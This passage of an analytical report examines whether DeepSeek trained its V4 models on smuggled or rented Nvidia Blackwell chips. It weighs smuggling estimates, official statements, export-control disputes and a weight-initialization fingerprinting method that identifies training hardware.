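The first estimate starts from the known allegations of diversion in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then increases it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment has the larger effect. For example, 100,000 detected chips imply a total of 400,000 if investigators find a quarter of all smuggled chips, but only 125,000 if they find 80%. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% reasonable, with a central value of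 25%, and gets a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each usually selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer, which gives a median of about 700,000. For both estimates, Epoch AI repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs to produce a range of totals. The combined estimate gives more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities.

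The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. No one knows how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI based its central value for the rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate also depends heavily on two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of cases. No court has established the quantity in either case. If most of Megaspeed's missing chips were found in a Malaysian warehouse, the diversion estimate would fall considerably.

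Two other estimates are broadly similar to Epoch AI's, but they are not independent checks on it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from that work. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk also started from the think tank's figure and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

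Epoch AI counts only chips that physically entered China, not offshore chips accessed remotely, and does not break the count down by the company using them. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

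## What the US official said in February 2026

On 23 February 2026 an unnamed senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest AI model, then unreleased, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The official said the chips were probably in a cluster at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, and that the United States believed DeepSeek would remove "technical indicators" that might reveal its use of American chips. The official would not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, but said US policy was "we're not shipping Blackwells to China".

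The official presented the training as a fact, the location as likely and the removal of traces as a prediction. The prediction is hard to test because, if the model had no traces of Blackwell, DeepSeek might have removed them or might have trained it on other chips. If the model did have traces, the official would be right about the chips but wrong that DeepSeek would remove the evidence. Unemployment Labs looked for such traces in V4's weights nine months later.

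The location matters because renting Blackwell chips abroad was generally lawful in 2025, while exporting them to China without a licence was not. Even so, Reuters wrote only that the training "could represent" a violation of export controls.

Two days later, Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026) reported that the official also said DeepSeek planned to say publicly that it had trained the model on Huawei's chips. Such a statement might have been partly true, since The Information had reported in August 2025, citing three people, that DeepSeek had decided to train some of its models on Huawei chips.

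The second Reuters article mainly reported that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers several weeks to prepare their software for V4, while Nvidia and AMD got no early access. This was unusual, since DeepSeek had previously worked closely with Nvidia's engineers. Reuters could not establish the reason. A company with banned chips might well want to avoid contact with Nvidia, but Ben Bajarin, a technology analyst, thought the decision was probably part of a Chinese government strategy to put American hardware at a disadvantage. Early access mostly affects how well a chip runs a finished model, so DeepSeek's choice of who got it doesn't show which chips it used for training.

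### The distillation allegation

The official also said that the model had probably relied on distillation, using models from companies including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions and trains a new model to produce similar ones. Reuters described a variant in which the older, stronger model grades the new model's answers.

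OpenAI and Anthropic had already made the accusation about distillation. According to an April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts in campaigns by DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies. Distillation may break an American company's terms of service, but a developer can do it on any hardware, so this allegation is not evidence for or against the one about Blackwell chips.

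### The responses

Nvidia declined to comment, though in December it had called such smuggling "far-fetched". DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not reply to Reuters. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "drawing ideological lines" and to "expansive use of export controls" but did not mention the chips.

At a press conference in Beijing the next day, a Reuters reporter asked whether the official's claim was accurate and whether Chinese companies had any way to use Blackwell chips without violating the controls. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied, "I'm not familiar with what you mentioned" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026*, 2026). She added that China had already made its position on US chip exports clear. None of these responses confirmed or denied that DeepSeek had the chips.

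### Comparison with the December report

| | December 2025 report | February 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Six unnamed people, cited by The Information | One unnamed senior official, cited by Reuters |
| Chip type | Blackwell (B200 and B100 in PhoneArena's version) | Blackwell |
| Number | "Several thousand" (2,000 to 2,300 in PhoneArena's version) | None |
| Route | Through data centers in countries allowed to buy the chips, then into China in pieces | The official declined to say |
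| Location | China, with no site named | Probably DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia |
| Model | DeepSeek's "next major model" | DeepSeek's latest model, then unreleased |
| Purpose | Developing the model | Training the model |

Both accounts describe DeepSeek using Blackwell chips inside China, and both almost certainly refer to V4. The official's claim that the model was "trained on" Blackwell chips is slightly stronger, because it should mean that the chips were used to produce at least part of the final weights. "Developing" a model could mean only experiments and abandoned runs.

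The official's statement doesn't support the figure of 2,000 to 2,300 chips, since it would fit a cluster of 500 or 10,000 equally well. It also doesn't support the story about dismantled data centers, because the official would not discuss how the chips had arrived.

Reuters did not quote the official as calling the chips smuggled. Bill Huizenga, a Republican who chairs a House subcommittee on foreign affairs, opened a hearing the next day by saying Reuters had reported that DeepSeek used "illegally smuggled" Blackwell chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026). His statement combined Reuters's account with The Information's. Smuggling is the obvious inference if the chips were in Inner Mongolia, but the explicit claim came from The Information's sources.

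### Whether the official confirms the report independently

Reuters described the statement as "U.S. government confirmation" that DeepSeek had the chips. That description is too strong for a claim by one unnamed official who showed no evidence, especially as the department responsible for the controls did not respond. The Information published no documents or photographs in the opening of its report either.

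An earlier version of the Reuters story, run by the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, called the news "not previously reported" and did not mention The Information. The later version credits The Information with the smuggling story and presents only the government's confirmation and the Inner Mongolia site as new. The reporters may therefore not have been thinking of The Information's December story when they spoke to the official, which makes it a little less likely that they prompted the official with it.

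The official could easily have known about The Information's report anyway. On 12 December 2025, two days after it appeared, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited that day's news in a letter to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as showing that DeepSeek was "forced to rely on smuggled Nvidia chips". Information could also have passed from the government to The Information, whose six sources may have included American officials or people who had spoken to American investigators.

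Still, the official probably had some separate information, because neither the Inner Mongolia site nor the plan to credit Huawei appears in The Information's opening or in the other outlets' accounts of its report. The government had also been interested in DeepSeek's chips since at least June 2025, when a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get advanced American chips illegally. Reuters repeated the accusation in *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*.

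Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that DeepSeek was hiring engineers for the Inner Mongolia data center, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. This suggests that the site exists, but not that it contains Blackwell chips.

How much the official's statement adds to the December report depends on the official's sources. Suppose the report alone justified odds of 3 to 1 (75%) that DeepSeek had a substantial number of Blackwell chips in China. If the official was only repeating the press, the odds would not change. If the official had separate intelligence and was four times as likely to make the statement if it was true as if it was false, the odds would rise to 12 to 1 (about 92%). The multiplier of four is only an illustration. A modest increase seems right, because the official knew of a specific site but the government has published nothing to back up the claim.

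### The dispute over H200 sales

The official spoke while US policymakers were arguing over how many American chips China should be allowed to buy. President Trump had suggested in August 2025 that Nvidia might sell China a scaled-down Blackwell chip, then changed his mind. He approved sales of the H200 in December, but shipments were still stalled in late February over the conditions of sale. One condition required exporters to identify their customers' remote users in certain countries, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

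Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the administration of using export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations with China", according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, defended the policy and stressed that Blackwell and the coming Rubin generation would remain unavailable to China. If DeepSeek already had Blackwell chips, that restriction had failed at least once.

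Reuters quoted two former Biden administration officials who saw the news as an argument against the H200 sales. Chris McGuire argued that companies "brazenly violating" export controls could not be trusted to respect a licence condition against helping the Chinese military. Saif Khan thought DeepSeek's reliance on smuggled chips showed how few good chips China could make itself, so H200s would be "a lifeline".

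David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia took the other side, arguing that selling advanced chips to China discourages Huawei and other Chinese competitors from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Reuters did not quote either man on the DeepSeek allegation, but the allegation can fit their view too. A company that goes to great lengths to get Nvidia chips evidently prefers them to Huawei's, and legal sales might keep it dependent on Nvidia.

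The allegation is better evidence for Khan's argument than for the claim that sales would hold Huawei back. It suggests that DeepSeek was short of good chips, but it can't show how Huawei would respond to more competition. Licensed sales could also add far more to China's computing supply than the smuggling attributed to DeepSeek. The 100,000 H200s that James later reported as the likely upper limit for ByteDance or Tencent would have about 19 times the nominal computing power of 2,300 B200s.

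The timing gives some reason for caution about the official's motives, since an opponent of the H200 sales would have had a reason to publicize the allegation. But the claim also embarrassed the administration the official worked for, and the official would not comment on how it might affect a pending decision on whether DeepSeek could buy H200s. It is unclear whether the White House had approved the disclosure.

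### US government action since then

By early December 2026 US authorities had announced no charge, sanction or formal finding about DeepSeek's alleged Blackwell chips.

The US came closest to sanctioning DeepSeek in 2025, before the official spoke, when a committee of several government departments approved adding it to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. American suppliers need a licence to sell to companies on the list, and the government usually refuses. Reuters, which reported the approval on 16 June 2026, said Commerce had not yet published the listing, or those of more than 100 other companies. Its sources said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was avoiding new Chinese listings because he feared raising tensions with Beijing. Listing DeepSeek would change little for Blackwell chips, which already need a licence, but it would also cover less advanced American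 technology.

In its April report, the House Select Committee on the CCP cited the December report and the official's statement together and concluded that restricted chips "may already be operating" inside leading Chinese AI companies. The committee relied on press reports and added no evidence of its own about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips. It also asked Congress to have BIS consider DeepSeek for the Entity List, but its reason was distillation.

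Freifeld's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that BIS guidance of 31 May on Chinese companies' overseas units did not require data centers to stop using the chips they already had. According to the political news service Legis1, Huizenga pressed Kessler at a July hearing about the guidance, which appeared to let Chinese companies keep even smuggled Blackwell chips.

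In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory on distillation. They named DeepSeek as one of six Chinese companies that had extracted knowledge from American models "at an industrial scale", according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). Within seven months, named agencies had publicly made a finding on one of the official's two main allegations, but not on the one about chips. American AI companies can see and report suspicious use of their own models, whereas evidence about a cluster in Inner Mongolia would be harder to get and perhaps harder to publish.

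On 16 November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) announced that they had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since Trump returned to office. Their statement was mainly about Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and did not mention DeepSeek.

The lack of a case against DeepSeek is only weak evidence that it did nothing wrong. Commerce had diplomatic reasons to hold back. On 3 December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported that Commerce investigators had turned to the FBI as their cases stalled, and quoted one source as saying that cases had "died inside Commerce".

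## DeepSeek's denial and the lawful explanations

According to PhoneArena, DeepSeek denied using Blackwell chips and said it was training its next model on Nvidia H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C. The article includes no quotation, named spokesperson or source for this, and no original statement by DeepSeek is known. DeepSeek did not respond to The Information in December or to Reuters in February.

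PhoneArena may have pieced the denial together from older facts. DeepSeek had disclosed that it trained V3 on H800s, and The Information had reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek would train some models on Huawei's chips. A hurried writer could have turned these into a claim about the next model. Alternatively, DeepSeek may have made the statement somewhere obscure. Even a genuine denial would be weak evidence, because a company with smuggled chips would have a strong reason to deny having them.

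### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and V4-Flash has 284 billion. DeepSeek trained them on 33 trillion and 32 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The report covers the models' design, software and training settings in detail, but its sections on infrastructure and training don't give the type of chip, the number of chips or the GPU-hours. DeepSeek published all three for V3.

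This looks like a deliberate omission, but DeepSeek could have had a reason other than smuggling. Beijing had been pressing technology companies to use domestic chips, as The Information noted in August 2025, so DeepSeek may not have wanted to advertise that it still depended on Nvidia.

The training and infrastructure sections mention Huawei's hardware once. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The sub-networks sit on different chips, which must exchange a lot of data. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that lets the chips keep calculating while the data is in transit, and they "validated" it on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The software made ordinary inference (running a finished model) 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and some time-sensitive tasks up to 1.96 times. DeepSeek gave no comparable figure for the calculations that update the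 weights, and it published only the Nvidia version of the code.

Some of the technical vocabulary suggests DeepSeek did most of the training on Nvidia chips. For example, to make training runs exactly repeatable, its engineers gave each "SM" its own storage while the chips worked backwards through the model to find the errors. SM stands for streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for the processor cores in its GPUs. Hopper and Blackwell chips both have SMs, so the term doesn't show which generation DeepSeek used.

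DeepSeek's use of 4-bit numbers in V4 is a weaker clue. Late in training, DeepSeek adapted the model to store many of its weights in 4 bits and do some of its attention calculations in 4-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek said would speed up those calculations. Blackwell chips and Huawei's new Ascend 950 can do this arithmetic directly, but Hopper chips can't, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026). DeepSeek may therefore have had some newer chips to test on, or it may just have been designing for hardware it expected to use later. During training, it converted the 4-bit weights back to 8 bits, which Hopper chips handle well.

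### The case for older Nvidia chips

DeepSeek could probably have trained V4 without any Blackwell chips. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens multiplied by the number of active weights, which are the weights the model uses for each token. Scaling up V3's disclosed GPU-hours therefore gives an estimate of how many V4 would have needed on H800s. The last column assumes 10,000 H800s, the number SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek and High-Flyer.

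| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | H800 GPU-hours | Time on 10,000 H800s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.8 million (disclosed) | 12 days |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | about 2.1 million | 9 days |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | about 8.2 million | 34 days |

Training both V4 models would have taken 10,000 H800s about six weeks in total. The true figure would probably be higher, because V4 has a more complicated design and DeepSeek had trouble keeping its training stable. The estimate also leaves out experiments and failed runs. But even at twice the GPU-hours, the same chips would have finished in under three months.

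DeepSeek could have bought those H800s legally. Allen testified to Congress that China bought an "enormous number" of A800s and H800s in the year before the United States barred them in October 2023. Precise figures aren't available, but Nvidia's total sales to China in roughly that period came to more than $9 billion.

DeepSeek also had help using its H800s efficiently. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support with the model that became famous as R1, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Moolenaar criticised the results of this support but accepted that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as "a legitimate commercial partner", according to a Reuters story carried by LexisNexis.

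ChinaTalk took a similar view when V4 was released. It wrote that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia chips and had been "stuck using old Hoppers", while other Chinese developers relied on smuggled chips and on Nvidia chips rented abroad. But the article doesn't explain how ChinaTalk knew which Nvidia chips DeepSeek had, or discuss The Information's report.

All this shows that DeepSeek didn't need Blackwell chips, but it may still have used them. Faster chips would have left more time for experiments, and DeepSeek was evidently short of computing power. Baptista reported for Reuters that, at V4's launch, DeepSeek blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity" for limited access to V4-Pro and for a price up to 12 times that of V4-Flash. The evidence against the Hopper explanation also includes The Information's six sources, the US official's statement and the Blackwell fingerprint that Unemployment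 Labs later found in V4's weights.

### Training on Huawei's chips and running on them

Much of the coverage of V4 presented it as a model for Huawei's chips. It does run on them, but that is little evidence of which chips were used to train it. To answer a prompt, a chip only has to pass text through fixed weights. Training is harder because the chips must also store intermediate results and keep updating the weights, often for weeks. A chip failure can interrupt the run, and small numerical errors can build up. Developers can train a model on Nvidia's chips and then, with suitable software, run it on Huawei's.

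Huawei's announcement was mostly about running V4. The South China Morning Post reported that Huawei described its Ascend systems as "fully adapted" to V4 for inference, and that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training. TrendForce reported that Huawei also provided sample code for fine-tuning V4, but fine-tuning adjusts a finished model and needs far less computing power than the original training.

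Hours after the release on 24 April 2026, Huawei made the stronger claim that its chips had done part of V4-Flash's training, Baptista reported. The Jakarta Post's *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* (2026) reported more loosely that Huawei's chips contributed to "some of the V4's training process". The US official had predicted in February that DeepSeek would publicly credit Huawei's chips with the training. The credit came from Huawei instead, and DeepSeek did not say whether it had used Nvidia chips. Quartz's *DeepSeek is back with a new open-source AI model* (2026) noted that the split between the two companies' hardware was unknown.

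"Part of the training" could also mean a fairly small role. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model generates many answers and the developer rewards the better ones. Generating the answers is inference, even though it happens during training, and it is one of the tasks DeepSeek's data-exchange software was meant for. V4-Flash could have generated answers on Huawei's chips while Nvidia chips updated its weights. This is only one possibility, but it would make Huawei's claim true even if none of the main training happened on Ascend chips.

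DeepSeek had also struggled with Ascend chips the year before. According to Tom's Hardware, reports in August 2025 claimed that Huawei's servers couldn't handle training R2, the planned successor to R1, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascend servers for inference. The Chinese news site 36Kr, in a passage translated by ChinaTalk, reported a "relatively serious" training failure in mid-2025 and attributed V4's delay partly to moving DeepSeek's training software from Nvidia to Ascend. Both may describe the same failure. 36Kr's account suggests that DeepSeek kept trying to train on Ascend, which is consistent with Huawei's chips having some part in V4.

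The available Ascend chips were not well suited to V4 either. The 910C, the chip in PhoneArena's supposed denial, lacks hardware for the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic DeepSeek used in training. The Ascend 950 has it, but DeepSeek did not expect large numbers of them until the second half of 2026, after V4's release.

By July 2026 engineers had shown that Ascend chips could train models of this size. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of the finished V4 models on one of Huawei's large Ascend systems. According to its abstract, the engineers got 34.22% of the chips' theoretical speed, 2.93 times as much as with the existing open-source method. The older method therefore reached only about 12%. OODA Loop's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China's AI self-reliance* reports that a team that included Huawei used 910Cs for the post-training of V4-Pro, which may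 be the same project.

A 34% rate is close to the 35% that Unemployment Labs assumes for Blackwell chips. But the engineers started from weights DeepSeek had already trained, and did not reach this rate until months after V4's release. If 12% was typical of what others could get from Ascend chips before then, training V4-Pro from scratch on them would have been very slow. Huawei's chips probably contributed to V4-Flash, but they are unlikely to have done most of the training for either model.

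### Renting Blackwell chips abroad

DeepSeek could also have used Blackwell chips legally by renting them outside China. In a typical arrangement, a company in a country such as Malaysia or Indonesia buys the servers and installs them in a local data center. The Chinese customer rents them, uploads its training data and code, runs the training remotely and downloads the finished weights. The chips never enter China, but the weights are the same as if the training had run there.

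Grunewald explains that this was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. DeepSeek could therefore have rented B200s from a Malaysian company, but not from its own subsidiary. The line between renting and owning is not always clear. Alibaba rented servers from Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and reportedly also lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the Megaspeed chips it had been unable to locate. If true, Megaspeed would mostly be an example of offshore access rather than smuggling.

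The Biden administration had tried to tighten the rules just before it left office. According to PC Gamer, a former official from that administration said its last rule would have let the US government scrutinise the customers for advanced chips as well as the exporters. The Trump administration decided not to enforce it, so in 2025 companies were largely responsible for checking whom they were dealing with.

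Renting chips stayed generally lawful until the interim rule of 19 November 2026, almost seven months after DeepSeek released V4. But limits on military end uses still applied to rented chips, and Reuters had reported in 2025 that US officials believed DeepSeek was aiding China's military. A data center that knew of such a use might have needed a licence to serve DeepSeek.

Some of these arrangements were much larger than anything attributed to DeepSeek. Unemployment Labs cites a *Wall Street Journal* report on about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance's use in Malaysia, costing more than $2.5 billion. That is about 16 times PhoneArena's upper figure of 2,300 chips for DeepSeek. A cluster the size DeepSeek reportedly used would not have been unusual in this market.

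### INF Tech's chips in Indonesia

INF Tech's deal with the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat is a useful comparison because it involved 2,304 chips, almost the same number as DeepSeek reportedly used. Aivres sold Indosat the servers and helped it sign up INF Tech as a customer. Representatives of Qi Yuan, who founded INF Tech and heads an AI institute at Fudan University, took part in the negotiations, but INF Tech signed the contract. The company planned to train models for finance and scientific research, according to PC Gamer's summary of the *Wall Street Journal* investigation.

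Two things suggest that the racks stayed in Indonesia, despite the summary's mention of "Chinese shores". The lawyers thought the deal was legal, and Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, defended it by describing the rules for "any customer which is outside Indonesia", which sounds as if Indosat was selling computing from inside the country.

INF Tech told the *Journal* that it followed US export controls and did no research with military applications. Its case shows that a fairly small Chinese company could get remote access to more than 2,000 Blackwell chips in 2025, apparently without breaking US law. DeepSeek was much better known, which might have made suppliers more cautious, but it presumably had at least as much money.

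### Whether DeepSeek had such an arrangement

No public evidence identifies a data center, supplier or contract through which DeepSeek used Blackwell chips abroad. The State Department official who accused DeepSeek in June 2025 of trying to use shell companies came closest, telling Reuters that it was also seeking remote access to American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. If the official was right, DeepSeek was interested in renting chips, but this doesn't show that it found a willing supplier.

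DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, refers to "our GPU cluster" and describes the company's own software for scheduling jobs and storing data across it. This sounds like a cluster DeepSeek controlled, perhaps in one of its own data centers, but a customer that rents a whole cluster can usually install its own software too. The hardware fingerprint can't show where the chips were either, because a B200 would leave the same pattern in Malaysia as in Inner Mongolia.

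The Information's sources and the US official both placed the chips in China, which is the main evidence against the offshore explanation. They could have been wrong about the location, particularly if some of them knew only that servers had gone to Southeast Asia. DeepSeek could also have used both smuggled chips in China and rented chips abroad, which would make its use of Blackwell chips partly lawful.

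## What DeepSeek's released models show about the type and number of chips

The first technical evidence about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips came from the weights of its models. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published an analysis of traces that hardware leaves in a model before training begins. He found that the traces in V4-Flash match B200 or B300 chips and those in V4-Pro match GB200 or GB300 chips. V4's published size and training data allow a rough estimate of how many chips DeepSeek had, which the traces can't show.

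### How a chip leaves a trace in the weights

Before training, a developer sets a model's weights to small numbers that look random. If all the weights started out equal, training would keep giving them the same corrections and they would stay equal. A program generates the numbers from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly. PyTorch, the software most developers use to train models, generates these numbers on Nvidia chips with a generator called Philox.

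Filling in billions of weights one at a time would take far too long, so PyTorch divides the job among many parallel workers, called threads. Each thread puts its own sequence of numbers, which depends on the seed, in particular places in the table of weights. According to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026), PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per processor core when the table is large enough. A chip with more cores therefore uses more threads.

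| Chips | Cores | Threads | DeepSeek model that matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200 and H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 | V3 |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 | V4-Flash |
| GB200 and GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 | V4-Pro |

Owen compares the threads to a team of writers filling a long row of boxes. With 48 writers, the first one fills boxes 1, 49, 97 and so on, but with 40, the same writer fills boxes 1, 41, 81 and so on. Each writer has the same list of numbers in both cases, but most of the numbers end up in different boxes. The two arrangements match only in the first 40 boxes, so the share of numbers that stay in place shrinks as the row gets longer. In DePue's simplified version, that share was 6%.

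Training then changes most of the weights but leaves some almost untouched. A language model has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, and developers usually reserve a few rows for tokens they might need later. If a reserved token never appears in the training text, its row keeps its starting values almost exactly, as Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints* explains. The weights that training changes can also still faintly resemble their starting values.

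Faint traces can add up to strong evidence because a model has so many weights. The strength of a match, in standard deviations, is roughly the correlation multiplied by the square root of the number of values compared. A correlation of 0.01 would be too weak to see on a graph, but over 25 million weights it would be 50 standard deviations from the value expected by chance.

### How the search finds a match

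DePue had to recover the seed and the number of threads from the finished weights. The search has five steps:

1. Select weights from the released model that are likely to have kept some trace of their starting values.
2. Choose a possible seed and number of threads, and generate the starting values that this combination would have produced.
3. Measure how closely those values match the released weights.
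4. Repeat this for about 6 trillion combinations and keep the best one.
5. Test the best combination on other weights from the same model, without adjusting it.

The right seed with the wrong number of threads produces the right numbers in the wrong places, so a good match needs both to be correct. The last step is to check the match on weights that weren't used in the search. A search through trillions of combinations will always turn up something that looks like a match, but a chance match should fail this check.

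DePue reports the strength of each match in sigma, or standard deviations. He expected the strongest match produced by chance in a search of this size to reach about 8 sigma, which is slightly cautious, since a one-in-6-trillion result on a bell curve is a little over 7 sigma from the average. Across the six Chinese models he linked to Blackwell, the strongest evidence for each ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The weakest individual test he reports reaches 20 sigma.

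Luck is therefore not a realistic explanation for the match. But a very high sigma doesn't rule out having misinterpreted the match, for example by overlooking another type of chip that uses the same number of threads.

### Checks on the method

DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the result agreed with the developer every time. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia said it used the GB200 for one phase of the model's training, and the model matches a 152-core chip. By themselves, 24 correct results out of 24 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%, so the tests on actual chips are important too.

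The most direct of these tests involved V4-Flash. *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes how DePue ran standard PyTorch on a B300 and compared the output with 469 rows of the model's weights. The correlation was above 0.99 in 461 rows, and 445 rows were identical to the last bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. DePue did a similar test for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and a GB200 reproduced all 13 rows that had survived. V4-Pro was not tested this way on a physical chip, so the evidence for it is less direct.

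The only other hardware DePue identified that could produce the same pattern is the MI300X, made by Nvidia's competitor AMD. A developer can set it to use only 148 or 152 of its processing units, and DePue confirmed that it then arranges the numbers the same way as a Blackwell chip. To find out which of the two was used for V4-Flash, he used a calculation that AMD and Nvidia chips perform slightly differently. He found 377 values for which the two makers' chips would give different results. V4-Flash's weights matched Nvidia's result for 363 of these and AMD's for none.

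This test was inconclusive for V4-Pro and the other four models. DePue still considers AMD very unlikely, because a company would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. Using AMD chips wouldn't have avoided US export controls, since exporting the MI300X to China also requires a licence.

The newest models DePue could analyse from five other Chinese companies (Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun) all match Hopper, which suggests that the method doesn't label every recent model as Blackwell. Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash, from August 2026, also matches Hopper, but its Ling-3.1-flash, from October, matches Blackwell. If a change in PyTorch had caused the new pattern, it would probably have appeared in all of these companies' models at about the same time.

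### B200s, B100s and GB200s

V4-Flash fits part of PhoneArena's description, since the B200 is one of the two chips PhoneArena named. But the method depends on the number of cores, and the B200 and B300 both have 148, so DePue's test on a B300 should have given the same result on a B200. The test therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek used B300s.

The fingerprint so far neither confirms nor rules out the B100s in PhoneArena's account, because Owen's list of core counts doesn't include the B100. If Nvidia made the B100 slower than the B200 by running the same 148 cores at a lower speed, the two chips would leave the same pattern. If Nvidia instead switched some cores off, V4-Flash's match with a 148-core chip would rule out the B100.

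V4-Pro fits the account less well. The two GPUs in a GB200 could loosely be called B200s, but each has four more active cores than a B200 in an ordinary server. They also usually come in 72-GPU racks, whereas smugglers reportedly preferred eight-GPU servers. DeepSeek may have obtained smuggled racks or used racks outside China.

The difference between the two V4 models also suggests that DeepSeek had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell system. The December report may have described only one of them, since a source who knew about a group of eight-GPU servers might not have known about the racks.

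The result is less informative for V3 because the H800, H100 SXM and H200 all have 132 active cores. V3's match with Hopper is consistent with DeepSeek's disclosure that it used H800s, but V3 would also match if DeepSeek had used banned H100s.

In September 2026, DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash, which it had retrained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, according to 量子位's *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！全新架构非对称Transformer，Engram用上了*. Unemployment Labs' main table of results doesn't include this model. Testing it next could show whether DeepSeek was still using Blackwell chips several months after V4.

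### From the starting values to the training

The fingerprint shows what kind of chip DeepSeek used to generate a model's starting values, which is a tiny part of the work of making the model. DeepSeek could have generated them on one machine and trained the model on others. In principle, one server with eight B200s could have generated V4-Flash's starting values, and one GB200 rack could have generated V4-Pro's. Stored at two bytes each, V4-Flash's 284 billion weights would take up about 570 gigabytes, and the server has more than 1,400 gigabytes of memory. V4-Pro's weights would take up about 3,200 gigabytes, and the rack has around 13,000.

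Still, DeepSeek probably also trained the models on Blackwell chips. Developers usually generate the starting values at the beginning of a training run, on the same chips they use for training. The 24 models with known hardware support this, because the fingerprint matched the developer's disclosure in every case, and such disclosures normally cover the chips used for training. However, these developers chose to disclose their hardware, so they may not be typical of companies that did not.

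DeepSeek would also have had to do the main training on other chips. Its older Hopper chips are a more plausible alternative than Huawei's, because Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* is that Chinese developers rarely use domestic chips for pre-training large models, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. But it would be strange for DeepSeek to own or rent enough Blackwell chips to start two models and then do most of the work on slower chips, unless the Blackwell cluster was very small.

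A company can use more than one generation of chips for the same model. Moonshot had started most of Kimi K2.7-Code's weights on Hopper chips, but a small part of the model matches the B200 or B300. A fingerprint therefore applies only to the part of the model where DePue found it and doesn't show every chip used for the model.

The fingerprint also can't show where the chips were, who owned them or how DeepSeek got access to them. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot's high-end Nvidia chips were in Thailand, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Chinese companies could generally rent such chips abroad when DeepSeek made V4, so DePue doesn't claim that DeepSeek or the other companies violated export controls.

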